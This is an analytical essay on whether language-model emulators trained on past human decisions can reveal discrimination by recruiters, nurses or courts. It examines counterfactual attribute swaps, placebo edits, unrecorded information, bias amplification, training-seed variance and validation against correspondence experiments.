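*Y* is the decision, *D* is the race the prosecutor perceives (*b* for Black, *w* for White), *X* is everything else in the case, and E means the average over cases. The formula treats *D* and *X* as separate, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that they are. Suppose the police arrest two men in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The location is the same in both files, but a prosecutor may find it unremarkable for the Black man and wonder what the White man was doing there. Giving both files the same location can therefore make them differ in how unusual the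 location seems.

Neither work rejects all testing for discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that experiments with matched applicants can be strong evidence. On this account, they persuade people because most of us agree that applicants with those credentials should get the same answer, whatever their race. Where people don't agree on how applicants should be treated, the experiment can't settle whether the employer discriminated. For example, if an employer turns away a man in a skirt and hires a woman in the same skirt, whether that is sex discrimination depends on what we think employers may fairly expect of men's and women's clothes.

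Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends the experiments on the simpler grounds that changing the name on a résumé changes a signal of race. If the two names differ only in what they signal about race, a difference in callbacks is evidence of racial discrimination, even if race is a social construction. Weinberger also thinks Greiner and Rubin ask for more detail than such a test needs, since the researcher doesn't have to know who sat on the hiring committee or when its members first noticed the name.

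Suppose a recruiter interviews "Connor" and rejects "DeShawn" on the same CV, and this happens often enough to rule out chance. Greiner and Rubin could say that perceived race changed the decisions, provided the names altered nothing else the recruiter believed. Weinberger could say much the same about the signal of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would accept that the names changed the decisions, but would deny that the experiment had isolated race from everything else. They could call the result discrimination only after arguing that the two applicants deserved equal treatment. None of them would claim to know how DeShawn's application would have fared had he been born White, because his life, and probably his CV, would have been different.

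I think Weinberger's condition is the most useful of these for an auditor, because it can fail in ways an auditor can check. It plausibly holds for a well-chosen pair of names on a short CV, but it plainly fails for Linh and Zofia, whose essays differ in much more than a signal. Whichever view is right, an emulator audit needs a further step, because the names have changed a prediction rather than a recruiter's decision. Guerra-Adames and colleagues avoid most of the dispute by calling their method a sensitivity analysis and not claiming to estimate causal effects.

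### Why names also signal class

Even names may not meet Weinberger's condition. Richer and poorer parents tend to choose different first names, so a name can suggest how much money or education a family had. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite several studies in which Black-sounding names led people to form beliefs about an applicant's social class or criminal record.

*Unpacking Name-Based Race Discrimination* (2023) reports that Americans tended to believe that people with names they perceived as Black had less education and were less productive. In a hiring experiment with real workers' data, participants were 30 percentage points more likely to hire workers they perceived as White than workers they perceived as Black. Adjusting for beliefs about productivity reduced the gap to 21 points, and adjusting for beliefs about noncognitive skills, such as reliability, reduced it to 20.

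The effect of race was 30 points if the lower opinion of a worker's productivity is part of perceiving someone as Black, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue, and about 20 if it is a separate belief that the name triggered. Collecting more data of the same kind won't settle which is right. For an audit of disparate treatment, I would start with the larger figure, because an employer who marks someone down over a racial stereotype about productivity is still treating that person worse because of race.

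Class is different because an employer could hold a name's class associations against White applicants too. An auditor can reduce the influence of class by using many names and pairing those that suggest similar backgrounds. The 2023 study is somewhat reassuring, because the penalty persisted when the researchers used only differences in how people perceived the race of the same name, and also when they left out distinctively Black names.

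Education can also affect how people perceive race. St'Anna, Sardoschau and Schmeisser (2026), in *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market*, found that university graduates were substantially more likely to be perceived as White than other people with the same skin tone. The same name might therefore be a weaker signal of race on a graduate's CV than on a school leaver's, even though the auditor made the same edit to both.

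### Can race be guessed after the obvious signs have gone?

A California law passed in 2022 requires race-blind charging, in which prosecutors make an initial decision on whether to charge someone from a report with names, skin colour and explicit mentions of race removed. Walia and colleagues developed bc2, a program that uses a language model to remove these details, and prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The program also removes addresses, neighbourhoods, shops, hairstyles and eye colour, which the law does not require.

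To find out how much evidence of race remained after redaction, the researchers took 1,445 reports from 36 states, each with a single arrestee whose race the police had recorded. They asked a language model, grok-4.3, to go through each report one type of cue at a time (names, places, clothes, jobs and so on) and rate from 0 to 100 how strongly that cue suggested a non-White arrestee. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict the arrestee's race from the ratings, testing it each time on a report they had left out of the training. To simulate a redaction, they dropped the ratings for the cues it would have removed.

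They measured accuracy within counties, because a prosecutor already knows which county a case comes from. The score is the chance that the model ranks a report with a non-White arrestee as more likely to involve a non-White person than a report with a White arrestee from the same county. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1.

| What the model could use | Score | 95% interval |
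|---|---|---|
| Everything in the report | 0.821 | 0.722–0.866 |
| What remains after the deletions California requires | 0.702 | 0.659–0.726 |
| What remains after bc2's deletions | 0.627 | 0.579–0.664 |
| Only basics such as the alleged offence and the county's population | 0.529 | 0.501–0.587 |

The full report adds 0.292 to the 0.529 from the basics alone. About 59% of that addition (0.173) remains after California's deletions, and about a third remains after bc2's.

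These figures are rough. No prosecutor tried to guess anyone's race, and Walia and colleagues say that experienced prosecutors might do better or worse than the model. If grok-4.3 was given a suspect's name when it rated his clothes, the name may have influenced that rating, which would make the redacted reports look more revealing than they are. Dropping ratings also assumes that the software deletes everything it should. In a separate check, 6.7% of narratives still contained at least one item that bc2 was meant to remove, down from 30% before the researchers improved its instructions.

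The second row matters most for an auditor who wants to swap race. Suppose the auditor takes a White man's report, gives him a name common among Black men, and changes any mention of his race or skin colour, which are the same items that California deletes. The cues behind the 0.702 remain and still suggest a White man. If the emulator reacts mainly to those cues, the audit will understate how much race matters. If it reacts to the mismatch between those cues and the new details, the audit could understate or overstate the effect.

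The auditor could change the address and hairstyle too, but these details may be evidence. A prosecutor needs to know whether the suspect matches the witness's description and perhaps whether the fight was outside his own home. Redaction has an advantage because it can replace the street name with "[Street 1]", while a swap has to name another street, which will have its own crime rate and reputation.

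### Placebo edits

An edit can also change a prediction for reasons unrelated to race or sex. A placebo edit, which leaves the protected attribute unchanged, measures this effect. Guerra-Adames and colleagues don't report one, but one of their tests shows why it is needed.

In one test, researchers removed the box for sex and changed the patient's sex only in the Bordeaux notes. The predictions became more urgent whether the change was from male to female or from female to male. The skew was −10.3 points for men's files and −12.3 for women's, so something other than the direction of the change was affecting the scores.

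The missing box may be the main cause, because the emulator had learned from files that included it. The paper doesn't make clear whether the unedited files lost their box too. If they kept it, the test compared files that had a box with files that didn't. The rewriting is probably not the main cause, because the full test also used rewritten notes, with the box changed to match, and there the shift common to both directions was only about a quarter of a point.

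Underneath that large shift there may still be a small reaction to sex, but the answer depends on the arithmetic. The men's files put the female version 10.3 points towards greater urgency, and the women's files put it 12.3 points towards less. A simple average of −10.3 and +12.3 gives a skew of 1.0 point against the female version, close to the 1.1 in the full test. Weighting by the number of files, as the researchers do for their main result, gives

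(40,082 × (−10.3) + 32,362 × 12.3) / 72,444 ≈ −0.2 points

and the disadvantage to women disappears. The two answers differ because there were more men's files than women's, so the shift caused by the editing no longer cancels out. In the full test that shift was so small that the weighting hardly matters.

Even the simple average assumes that editing disturbs men's and women's files equally. The auditor could test this with a placebo, having the same model rewrite men's notes as other men's notes while changing about as many words and removing the same box. The real edit gave a skew of −10.3 points. If the placebo gave −11.3, changing the sex would account for +1.0. If the placebo also gave −10.3, changing the sex would account for nothing. The auditor would then repeat the test on women's files. Any skew from the placebo is part of the audit's noise floor, the difference it would show if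 the decisions contained no bias.

Checking that the rewritten notes mean the same as the originals is not enough. Guerra-Adames and colleagues measured this with a standard similarity score, on which identical texts score 1. The Boston notes were closer to their originals than the Bordeaux notes, averaging 0.9996 compared with 0.969, yet the Boston predictions changed more than three times as often.

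For race, a placebo might replace one name common among White people with another, or one mostly White street with another. An auditor could also make Linh Tran's family Korean instead of Vietnamese, which takes about as much rewriting as making them Polish but leaves her Asian. If her predicted chance of admission fell as far in the Korean version as in the Polish one, the auditor would have little reason to attribute the drop to race. But only the Korean version could keep the story about the school bus, so a difference between the two predictions might still reflect the achievement missing from the Polish version.

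## When does the model's reaction reveal what people did?

Suppose an auditor has solved the editing problem, so that the two versions of every file differ only in the applicant's sex. The audit then measures how the emulator reacts to sex. To reach a conclusion about the recruiters, the auditor still has to argue that, because the emulator learned from the recruiters' decisions and reacts to sex, the recruiters must have reacted to sex too.

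That conclusion doesn't follow. An emulator can learn to react to sex from recruiters who ignored it, and it can learn from biased recruiters without reacting to the box that the auditor changes. Some notation helps to show why. Let *x* be the recorded file, *s* the applicant's sex, and *u* whatever the recruiters knew but nobody wrote down. A perfect emulator predicts the share of past applicants with that file and that sex whom the recruiters put forward:

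*m*(*x*, *s*) = Σᵤ P(yes | *x*, *s*, *u*) · P(*u* | *x*, *s*)

Changing the sex from woman to man therefore moves the prediction by

Σᵤ [P(yes | *x*, man, *u*) − P(yes | *x*, woman, *u*)] · P(*u* | *x*, woman) + Σᵤ P(yes | *x*, man, *u*) · [P(*u* | *x*, man) − P(*u* | *x*, woman)]

The audit reports only the total of the two sums. The sum before the plus sign is disparate treatment, the difference in how recruiters treated men and women about whom they knew the same things. The sum after it comes from differences in what recruiters knew about the men and the women.

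### A false alarm

Interviewers at a hypothetical firm give every applicant a short practical test and hire everyone who passes. They never consider sex, and they don't record the test results. Among applicants with the same file, 30% of men and 25% of women pass. The emulator correctly learns those rates, so the audit shows a gap of five percentage points against women.

The test may still be unfair. If it has little to do with the job, the women may have a good disparate impact claim. But the audit seems to have found disparate treatment where there was none.

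Unrecorded information can also hide a real bias. Suppose 35% of the women pass, but the interviewers reject one in seven of those women because of their sex. The firm then hires 30% of each sex, so the audit detects no bias.

Men who come to an emergency department may be sicker on average than women. Guerra-Adames and colleagues consider any such difference "controlled by construction" because each pair of files holds the documented case fixed, but this controls only for what the nurses wrote down. The emulator learned from different patients, who may also have differed in ways the nurses saw and didn't record. If men with a certain note looked grey and sweaty more often than women with the same note, the emulator will learn to give that note a more urgent score when the patient is male. It will then also give a more urgent score to the male version of a woman's file.

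The best remedy is a complete record of what the deciders saw, and online recruitment comes close to providing one. Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Monitoring hiring discrimination through online recruitment platforms*, followed recruiters' searches on a Swiss job site and used machine learning to adjust for every jobseeker characteristic that the recruiters could see. According to a seminar abstract for the study, recruiters contacted people from ethnic minorities 3–19% less often than otherwise identical natives, depending on the country of origin. This works because recruiters decide whom to contact from what they see on the site, but the records no longer cover everything they know once they have phoned a candidate.

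### A bias the audit misses

Now suppose the recruiters are biased. All the women who apply to a firm come from one women's college, and all the men come from another college. The recruiters put forward 30% of the men and 20% of the women, and the only reason for the difference is that they mark women down. The emulator can identify a woman by the box for sex or by her college, so its prediction might take the form

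30% − *a* (if the box reads "female") − *b* (if she went to the women's college)

Any *a* and *b* that add up to ten points fit the records equally well. An audit that changes only the box measures *a*. If training happens to produce *a* = 0 and *b* = 10, the audit will find no bias, even though the recruiters turned away a third of the women they would have put forward had they been men.

The same records could have come from recruiters who weren't biased against women but looked down on the college. In that case, an emulator with *a* = 10 would falsely indicate bias against women. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would contain the same overlap.

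Real applicants are more mixed, but partial overlaps are common. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recounts a 2018 news report that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". Changing the applicant's name and pronouns would leave that word in place. Auditors could change such details too, but only the ones they knew about. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a similar test for hiring software and acknowledges that the test detects influence only from the proxies it is given.

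### A gap lost in rounding

The firm in the earlier example hires 30% of men and 25% of women with equal files. If this time the whole gap is bias, an emulator that outputs only the more likely decision will still output "reject" for both versions of a file. The flip rate and the directional skew are then both zero, even though the firm rejects 50 in every thousand women because of bias.

Some auditors instead let the model draw its answer at random according to its probabilities. The results then look completely different:

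| Predicted chance, male / female version | Gap in probability | Rounded to the likelier decision | Drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 25% | 5 points | Flip rate 0%, skew 0 points | Flip rate 40%, skew 5 points |
| 52% / 48% | 4 points | Flip rate 100%, skew 100 points | Flip rate 50%, skew 4 points |

The 40% is almost entirely noise. Two random draws for the same unchanged file, with a 30% chance of success, would disagree 42% of the time. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for yes-or-no decisions. The expected flip rate is the average rate at which each version disagrees with itself, plus the square of the gap between their success rates. Here the square is 0.05² = 0.0025, so the bias accounts for only a quarter of a percentage point of the 40% flip rate. A flip rate no higher than the noise is therefore poor evidence of fairness.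 The skew is a much better measure of bias, because random disagreements cancel out and leave the five-point gap.

Comparing the probabilities directly avoids both the rounding and the random draws. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) asked the model Qwen3-32B whether the person in each of 4,472 short biographies was a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to turn an even chance into 38%. Yet swapping gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because the model was very confident about most of the biographies.

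The triage results are rounded in this way because the emulator outputs only its most likely score. The average change in probability could be larger or smaller than the 1.1 points in Bordeaux. The researchers could calculate it because the model is openly available.

### What the model learned before it saw the files

An emulator also has associations that come from pre-training on general text and from post-training, not from the recruiters. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) measured such associations in 19 models from nine organisations. The models answered yes-or-no questions about people in short biographies, such as whether the person was intelligent or hireable. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in a first name. A separate experiment compared texts with the same content in standard American English and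 African American English.

All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. But all 19 rated writers of African American English as less hireable, by 30.5 points. Eighteen models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Seventeen rated people with Asian names as more intelligent, and 18 rated them as less confident.

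Most of the name effects are small. Only 116 of 2,964 combinations of model, question and ethnic group remained significant after statistical correction, so the evidence is mainly the number of models that lean the same way. That agreement is weaker evidence than 19 independent results would be, because the models probably learned from much of the same text, and they all answered questions about the same 211 biographies.

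Small effects still matter because emulator audits are used to detect effects of that size. Suppose the recruiters treat Black and White applicants alike, the original model favours Black names by 3.1 points, and fine-tuning removes two thirds of that. The audit would show a skew of about one point in favour of Black applicants, close to the size of the Bordeaux result, but the skew would come entirely from the original model.

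The direction of the error would depend on which model the auditor chose. Gao and colleagues found that a model from 2023 favoured White-sounding names and that later models tended to do the reverse. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that 29 models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones, and traces the pattern to how developers train them.

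It is unclear how much of this survives fine-tuning. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that a model's earlier biases can persist even when the new data don't contain them. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that a model's cognitive biases mostly remained when researchers fine-tuned it on different instructions.

*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) suggests the opposite. One of its tasks was to classify people's occupations from their online biographies, and bias in the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation in the final bias. This task is closer to an emulator's, so the result deserves more weight. However, changing the associations in the fine-tuning data altered the results only occasionally, and only in models without pre-training. An emulator might therefore be slow both to pick up the recruiters' bias and to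 lose its own.

An auditor can avoid the problem by training another emulator from scratch on the firm's records alone, as the triage researchers did with the Bordeaux files. An emulator trained this way is usually somewhat less accurate, and a small employer won't have enough records to train one.

### Exaggeration and luck

Rounding a model's predictions to yes or no can inflate a gap as well as hide one. Suppose recruiters interview 52% of men and 48% of women, and nothing else in the files helps to predict their decisions. The most accurate rule is then to predict "interview" for every man and "reject" for every woman, which turns a four-point gap into a 100-point gap. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that when the data separate two outcomes poorly, even the best possible classifier can predict one of them nearly always, although the two were almost equally common.

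Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, planted artificial biases in a set of images to find out when models exaggerate them. The models did this mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the outcome. Job applications fit that description well, since the form states the applicant's sex, while the decision depends on dozens of details. The exaggeration also varied with the model's size, its accuracy, the amount of data and the stage of training, so an auditor can't use a standard factor to correct for it.

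Models can also exaggerate biases in human judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether twelve faces looked on average more happy or more sad, and their answers were slightly biased. A neural network trained on those answers showed a stronger version of the same bias. Such exaggeration is less of a problem for an audit that claims only to have found a bias than for one that also estimates how many women it affected.

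A model's behavior also depends partly on chance. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, mainly the order of the examples, and a different seed produces a slightly different model. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model six times, changing only the seed. On recordings similar to the training data, the error rates of the six versions differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. For Black speakers in another collection, they differed by 4.68 points. The usual statistical interval from a single version was only 1.76 points wide because it doesn't account for random variation in training.

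In a comparison that also varied how far the model compressed the audio, the random seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the ethnicity gap but only 9.4% of the variation in the gender gap. More training data generally reduced the seed's influence. The problem also occurs outside speech models. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) describes a text classifier whose accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across seeds while its measured unfairness ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, and *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reviews several similar findings.

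Guerra-Adames and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat their training with other seeds, so their interval of 0.9 to 1.3 points accounts only for chance in which patients ended up in the test half. Nobody knows how much the skew varies between training runs, but a standard deviation of half a point would widen the interval to about 0.1 to 2.1.

### People missing from the records

The logistics firm answered everyone who applied, so an emulator of its first screening can learn from every applicant. Later decisions are harder to study because the records cover only the applicants who reached those stages.

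Suppose, as an extreme case, that half the men and half the women with a given file are strong in ways the file doesn't show. Screeners phone each applicant and pass every man but only the strong women. A hiring panel then meets those who passed and hires everyone who is strong, regardless of sex, so it hires half the men it meets and all the women. An emulator of the panel's decisions would show a 50-percentage-point advantage for women, even though the firm's only bias was the screeners' bias against them.

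A related problem arises when an auditor wants to show that decisions were mistaken. An employer knows how well the people it hired performed, but has no such information about those it rejected. Laqueur and Copus (2022) faced this problem in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, which studied the New York State Parole Board. Between 2012 and 2015, 19,713 people had hearings, but the model was trained to predict arrests using only 4,168 men who left prison on parole. If the board had denied parole to men who seemed dangerous for reasons missing from the data, the model would underestimate the risk those men posed.

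The board denied parole to 6,784 men who left prison when their sentences expired, so their later arrests could still be observed. The model predicted their arrests accurately overall but slightly underestimated arrests for violent felonies. In 2017 the board's release rate rose to 31%, from an average of 20%, so the board was presumably releasing some men it would previously have kept in prison. For men released that year, the model predicted violent crime accurately and slightly underestimated other crime.

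Laqueur and Copus also predicted the board's own decisions and checked how the men it had turned down did at their next hearings, two years later. If the board had known something damaging that the data lacked, these men should have done worse than predicted, but they did not. An auditor using an emulator could run the same check on rejected applicants who applied again. If they succeeded about as often as the emulator predicted, the recruiters probably weren't relying on much lasting information that the files omit.

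### When the deciders wrote the file

Suppose a manager gives women a 3 for work that would earn a man a 4, and a promotion panel promotes everyone with a 4. Changing the sex on a woman's file leaves her rating at 3, so the audit misses the manager's bias. The rating is a tainted control, a recorded fact that is partly a product of bias. Removing ratings from the files doesn't solve the problem, because they also reflect how well people work. Without them, the emulator would use sex to estimate performance, as it did with the unrecorded test.

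Pina-Sánchez, Hamilton and Tennant, in *Estimating Discrimination in Sentencing*, describe the same choice in research on courts as a "pick your poison" dilemma. Remorse, for example, is a legitimate reason for a shorter sentence, but a judge has to decide whether it is genuine, and may believe some defendants more readily than others. A researcher who adjusts for remorse may therefore hide the judge's prejudice, but one who doesn't may mistake real differences between cases for prejudice.

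One study analysed 72,943 drug trafficking sentences from American federal courts to show how much the choice of controls matters. It estimated how other offenders' sentences differed from White offenders' sentences, with and without five controls that officials' discretion may have influenced, such as the final seriousness level and pre-trial detention. It then repeated the estimate with all 31 combinations of the five.

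| | Without the five controls | With all five | Range covering 95% of the combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black offenders | 9% longer | 6% longer | 4% to 12% longer |
| Hispanic offenders | 11% shorter | 5% longer | 18% shorter to 18% longer |

The estimate for Black offenders is fairly stable, but the estimate for Hispanic offenders can change direction depending on the choice of controls. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues draw no conclusion about Hispanic offenders.

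An auditor could follow their example by training one emulator with the suspect fields and one without, and reporting both results. This is harder with free text, which has no column to remove. In Bordeaux, the nurse who gave the score also wrote the note, so the note is a good guide to what she noticed. But if nurses describe the same pain in milder words when the patient is a woman, those words remain when the audit changes the patient's sex to male, and the audit misses that bias.

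### Why accuracy doesn't settle it

Guerra-Adames and colleagues point out that their emulator's kappa of 0.718 is within the range of 0.61 to 0.81 that published studies report for agreement between human experts. An emulator must predict well to reveal much about anyone, but a high score doesn't solve any of the problems described above.

A small bias hardly affects an emulator's accuracy. If a firm hires 30% of men and 25% of women with equal files, an emulator that reproduces those rates exactly has an average squared error of 0.1988. One that ignores sex and predicts 27.5% for everybody has an error of 0.1994, about 0.3% higher. If each emulator instead predicts the more likely decision for each applicant, the two are equally accurate. In the triage study's Boston data, an emulator retrained without sex markers agreed with the nurses slightly better than the original did, with a kappa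 of 0.627 against 0.603.

A more accurate model can even be more misleading. When the gap comes from an unrecorded test, the best possible emulator wrongly suggests that the interviewers were biased, while a slightly less accurate one that ignored sex would correctly clear them. In the example of the two colleges, the model is equally accurate however it splits the ten-point penalty. Törnberg similarly argues that, in text annotation, the usual comparison with a small sample of human labels is unlikely to expose the biases in the 19 models.

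### Which checks would help?

An auditor can test the method by planting a known bias and trying to recover it. Suppose the recruiters put forward 20% of the women. The auditor picks a quarter of the women who were put forward at random, changes their recorded decisions to "reject" and retrains the emulator. The measured gap should grow by five points. If it grows by two or twelve instead, the difference shows how much the method understates or overstates a bias of that size.

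*The Audit Decides the Verdict* used a planted control in a model audit. The audit measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller one ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so the audit could not reliably detect effects that small. The researchers added these disparities to rankings, which tests the statistics but not whether a model learns a bias from people. Hall and colleagues planted biases in training data, though for images, and a Chinese simulation planted inconsistency in court decisions. No emulator audit of real decisions appears to have planted a bias in its training data. A planted control also cannot show whether the original gap reflects bias. At the firm with the unrecorded test, planting a five-point bias would raise the gap from five points to ten, as it should, but the original five would still be a false alarm.

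The auditor can estimate the noise floor by shuffling the recorded decisions among applicants with similar files, regardless of sex. The decisions then still depend on experience and qualifications but no longer on sex. Shuffling across all the files would leave the emulator with nothing to learn. The auditor trains an emulator on the shuffled records, runs the audit and repeats the whole procedure perhaps twenty times. Any remaining skew comes from the original model, the rewriting or chance. This check can't expose omitted information either, because shuffling removes the gap between men and women whatever caused it.

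Emulator audits don't seem to have tried shuffling decisions, but model auditors have measured noise in simpler ways. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran sixteen invented medical cases ten times each without changing anything, and the model's decisions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues found that changing the patient's gender altered 14.9% of a model's answers to medical questions, while paraphrasing a sentence altered 14.1%. They also re-examined a published study of how changes to gender and writing style affect models' answers to three questions about patients' care. When they compared those changes with paraphrases that altered about as many words, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none of the five concerned gender. Rerunning unchanged text would have been too weak a check, because 14 of 24 effects exceeded the noise from reruns, but 12 of those 14 did not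 exceed the noise from paraphrasing.

A simpler method is to train, say, ten emulators with different random seeds and report how much the skew varies. Researchers have done this for speech recognition and text classification, but the triage study relied on a single run.

In a blinded re-decision, unlike in these checks, people decide again. Recruiters or nurses receive some of the original files and some of the altered ones, without knowing the purpose, and nobody gets both versions of the same file. Guerra-Adames and colleagues call this a reasonable gold standard for their own results but have not yet done it. The number of readings could be a problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 25%, a simple experiment needs about 1,250 readings of each version. For a difference of 1.1 percentage points, it needs about 27,000. An auditor could use far fewer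 by choosing the files where the emulator predicts the largest gaps, which would also test those predictions.

*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) came closest to this. The researchers trained a model to predict which defendants judges would jail, then used it to alter photographs of faces until the prediction changed. People who compared the altered faces noticed that the model predicted release more often for defendants who looked well-groomed or had heavier faces. Volunteers who were asked to play the judge, using criminal records with randomly altered photographs attached, showed the same preferences. So the model had led the researchers to a reaction that real people have. But the volunteers were not judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan say that establishing what causes judges' decisions is beyond their article's scope.

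The most informative check would be a correspondence experiment on the same deciders. Researchers would run one on a group of employers, train an emulator on each employer's records, and compare the two gaps. Because the researchers write the applications, no unrecorded difference between the applicants can cause a false alarm. Across enough employers, they could fit

experimental gap = α + β × emulator gap

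If the method worked perfectly, α would be 0 and β would be 1. A β well below 1 would mean that emulators exaggerate, and a β near 0 would mean that their results are little help in identifying which employers discriminate. The comparison would cover only what employers do with a paper application, and the experiment would have to take place close to the period the records cover.

No published study appears to have compared a model's reactions with those of the people whose decisions it was trained on. Gao and colleagues used the paired résumés from an earlier field experiment, but their models had not been trained on those employers' decisions.

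## What has been learned about hiring?

An emulator audit would be easiest to check in hiring. Social scientists have sent matched applications to employers for at least fifty years, so there is direct evidence of how recruiters react to an applicant's name. An emulator trained on recruiters' decisions should reproduce the results of those experiments.

### What do experiments show about recruiters?

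In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs. They usually sent each employer four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and gave one résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A White-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience.

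Of the 1,323 advertisements, 83% produced no callbacks. White applicants got more callbacks than Black applicants from 111 of them, and Black applicants got more from 46. In an emulator audit, this would be a flip rate of about 12% and a skew of about 5 points. In 107 of the 157 unequal results, the employer called back only one of the four applicants, which made it impossible to treat the two groups equally. The 46 employers who called back more Black applicants therefore didn't necessarily prefer them, and four applications reveal very little about any one employer.

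A stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.3 percentage points for White names but only 0.5 percentage points for Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that better credentials help Black applicants less, although on these figures alone the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance. An auditor could look for the same pattern by reporting an emulator's skew separately for strong and weak applications.

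Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, designed a much larger experiment to study individual companies. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 large employers, aiming for 1,000 per company, spread over 125 entry-level jobs in different counties. Each job was due to receive four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one of each pair and a distinctively White name on the other. The companies contacted about 25% of the White applicants and 23% of the Black applicants within 30 days, and the gap was 2.1 points after statistical adjustment. (Gao and colleagues give the figure as 1.6 points and conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 was larger. Compared with 2.1, it was about the same.)

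Companies varied widely around this average. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was not significant, but the gaps at individual companies had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because some favoured men and others women. An emulator trained on the pooled records of many such companies might show no skew, even if most of them discriminated.

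Even 1,000 applications give only a rough estimate for one company. With 500 applications under each kind of name and a contact rate of 24%, the standard error of the gap is about

√(0.24 × 0.76 × 2/500) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 points, which is more than the average gap. (Sending the applications in pairs to the same jobs reduces this somewhat.) Kline and colleagues still identified 23 companies that probably discriminate against Black applicants, and expected no more than about one of the 23 to be a mistake. They could do this because they had first estimated how gaps vary across all 108 companies, and most companies seemed to favour White applicants at least slightly. The same method identified one company that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women. In a follow-up, Kline, Rose and Walters (2024), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, graded 97 of the employers and published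 their names.

An auditor who has only one employer's records can't compare that employer with other companies, so the evidence from those records has to be stronger.

In the 2022 experiment, the gaps were similar whichever outside firm's software ran a company's hiring website, which suggests that screening software wasn't the main reason companies differed. Racial gaps were much smaller at companies that handled callbacks centrally. Central hiring teams may discriminate less, but the experiment did not determine how companies organised their hiring, so something else about those companies could explain the smaller gaps.

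Both experiments stopped at the first contact, and most of the jobs were junior. Researchers could in principle use an emulator to study job offers, promotions and senior appointments, where they can't easily send invented people.

### Has anyone built an emulator of recruiters?

No published study seems to have trained a language model on real recruiters' decisions, changed the applicants' sex or race in the files, and reported the results.

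Some work presented as being about hiring doesn't use hiring data. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* tests its method on census records and treats an income above $50,000 as a decision to advance the applicant. In those records, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women earned that much. A model trained on them predicts who earned more, not whom a recruiter would interview. The paper's other dataset comes from criminal justice.

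Hangartner and colleagues studied real recruiters on a Swiss job site, but they estimated the gap from the recruiters' behaviour rather than by swapping an attribute in a trained model.

### What did Amazon's tool prove?

Amazon accidentally came close to building an emulator when it tried to develop software to rank résumés. According to the 2018 news report, the tool learned to penalise the word "women's". *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (2024) cites it as an example of bias in résumé screening, and explains that such models often reflect institutional biases because they learn from previous hiring decisions.

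A hiring tool can penalise women even if the recruiters it learned from treated men and women alike. The penalty in Amazon's tool therefore doesn't show that the company's recruiters had been marking women down, though they may have been. Suppose 9,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company, and its recruiters hire 10% of each. The company now has 900 male recruits and 100 female ones. Because fewer women applied, the word "women's" will be rare in the recruits' résumés, and a tool that learns only from those résumés may give a low rank to any résumé that contains it.

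An emulator needs to learn from rejected applicants as well as hired ones. That would give it less reason to make this mistake, because the word would be equally common in both groups. Even then, a penalty for one word could reflect a job or college that often appears alongside it.

The Amazon case supports one part of the argument for emulator audits, that a model can pick up a pattern related to sex from a company's records without anyone intending it. It doesn't establish how the recruiters behaved or how large any bias was.

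### What have model audits found?

Nearly all the recent research on language models and hiring consists of model audits, which aren't evidence about recruiters.

In their audit of Texas teaching applications, Gaebler and colleagues first compared the ratings that GPT-3.5 gave to the real, unaltered applications. If only applicants with a 5 passed, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White ones. If a 4 was enough, White applicants passed more often, and if a 3 was enough, the groups passed at nearly equal rates. These estimates were imprecise. They also could not separate bias in the model from real differences between the applicants, which is why researchers swap names.

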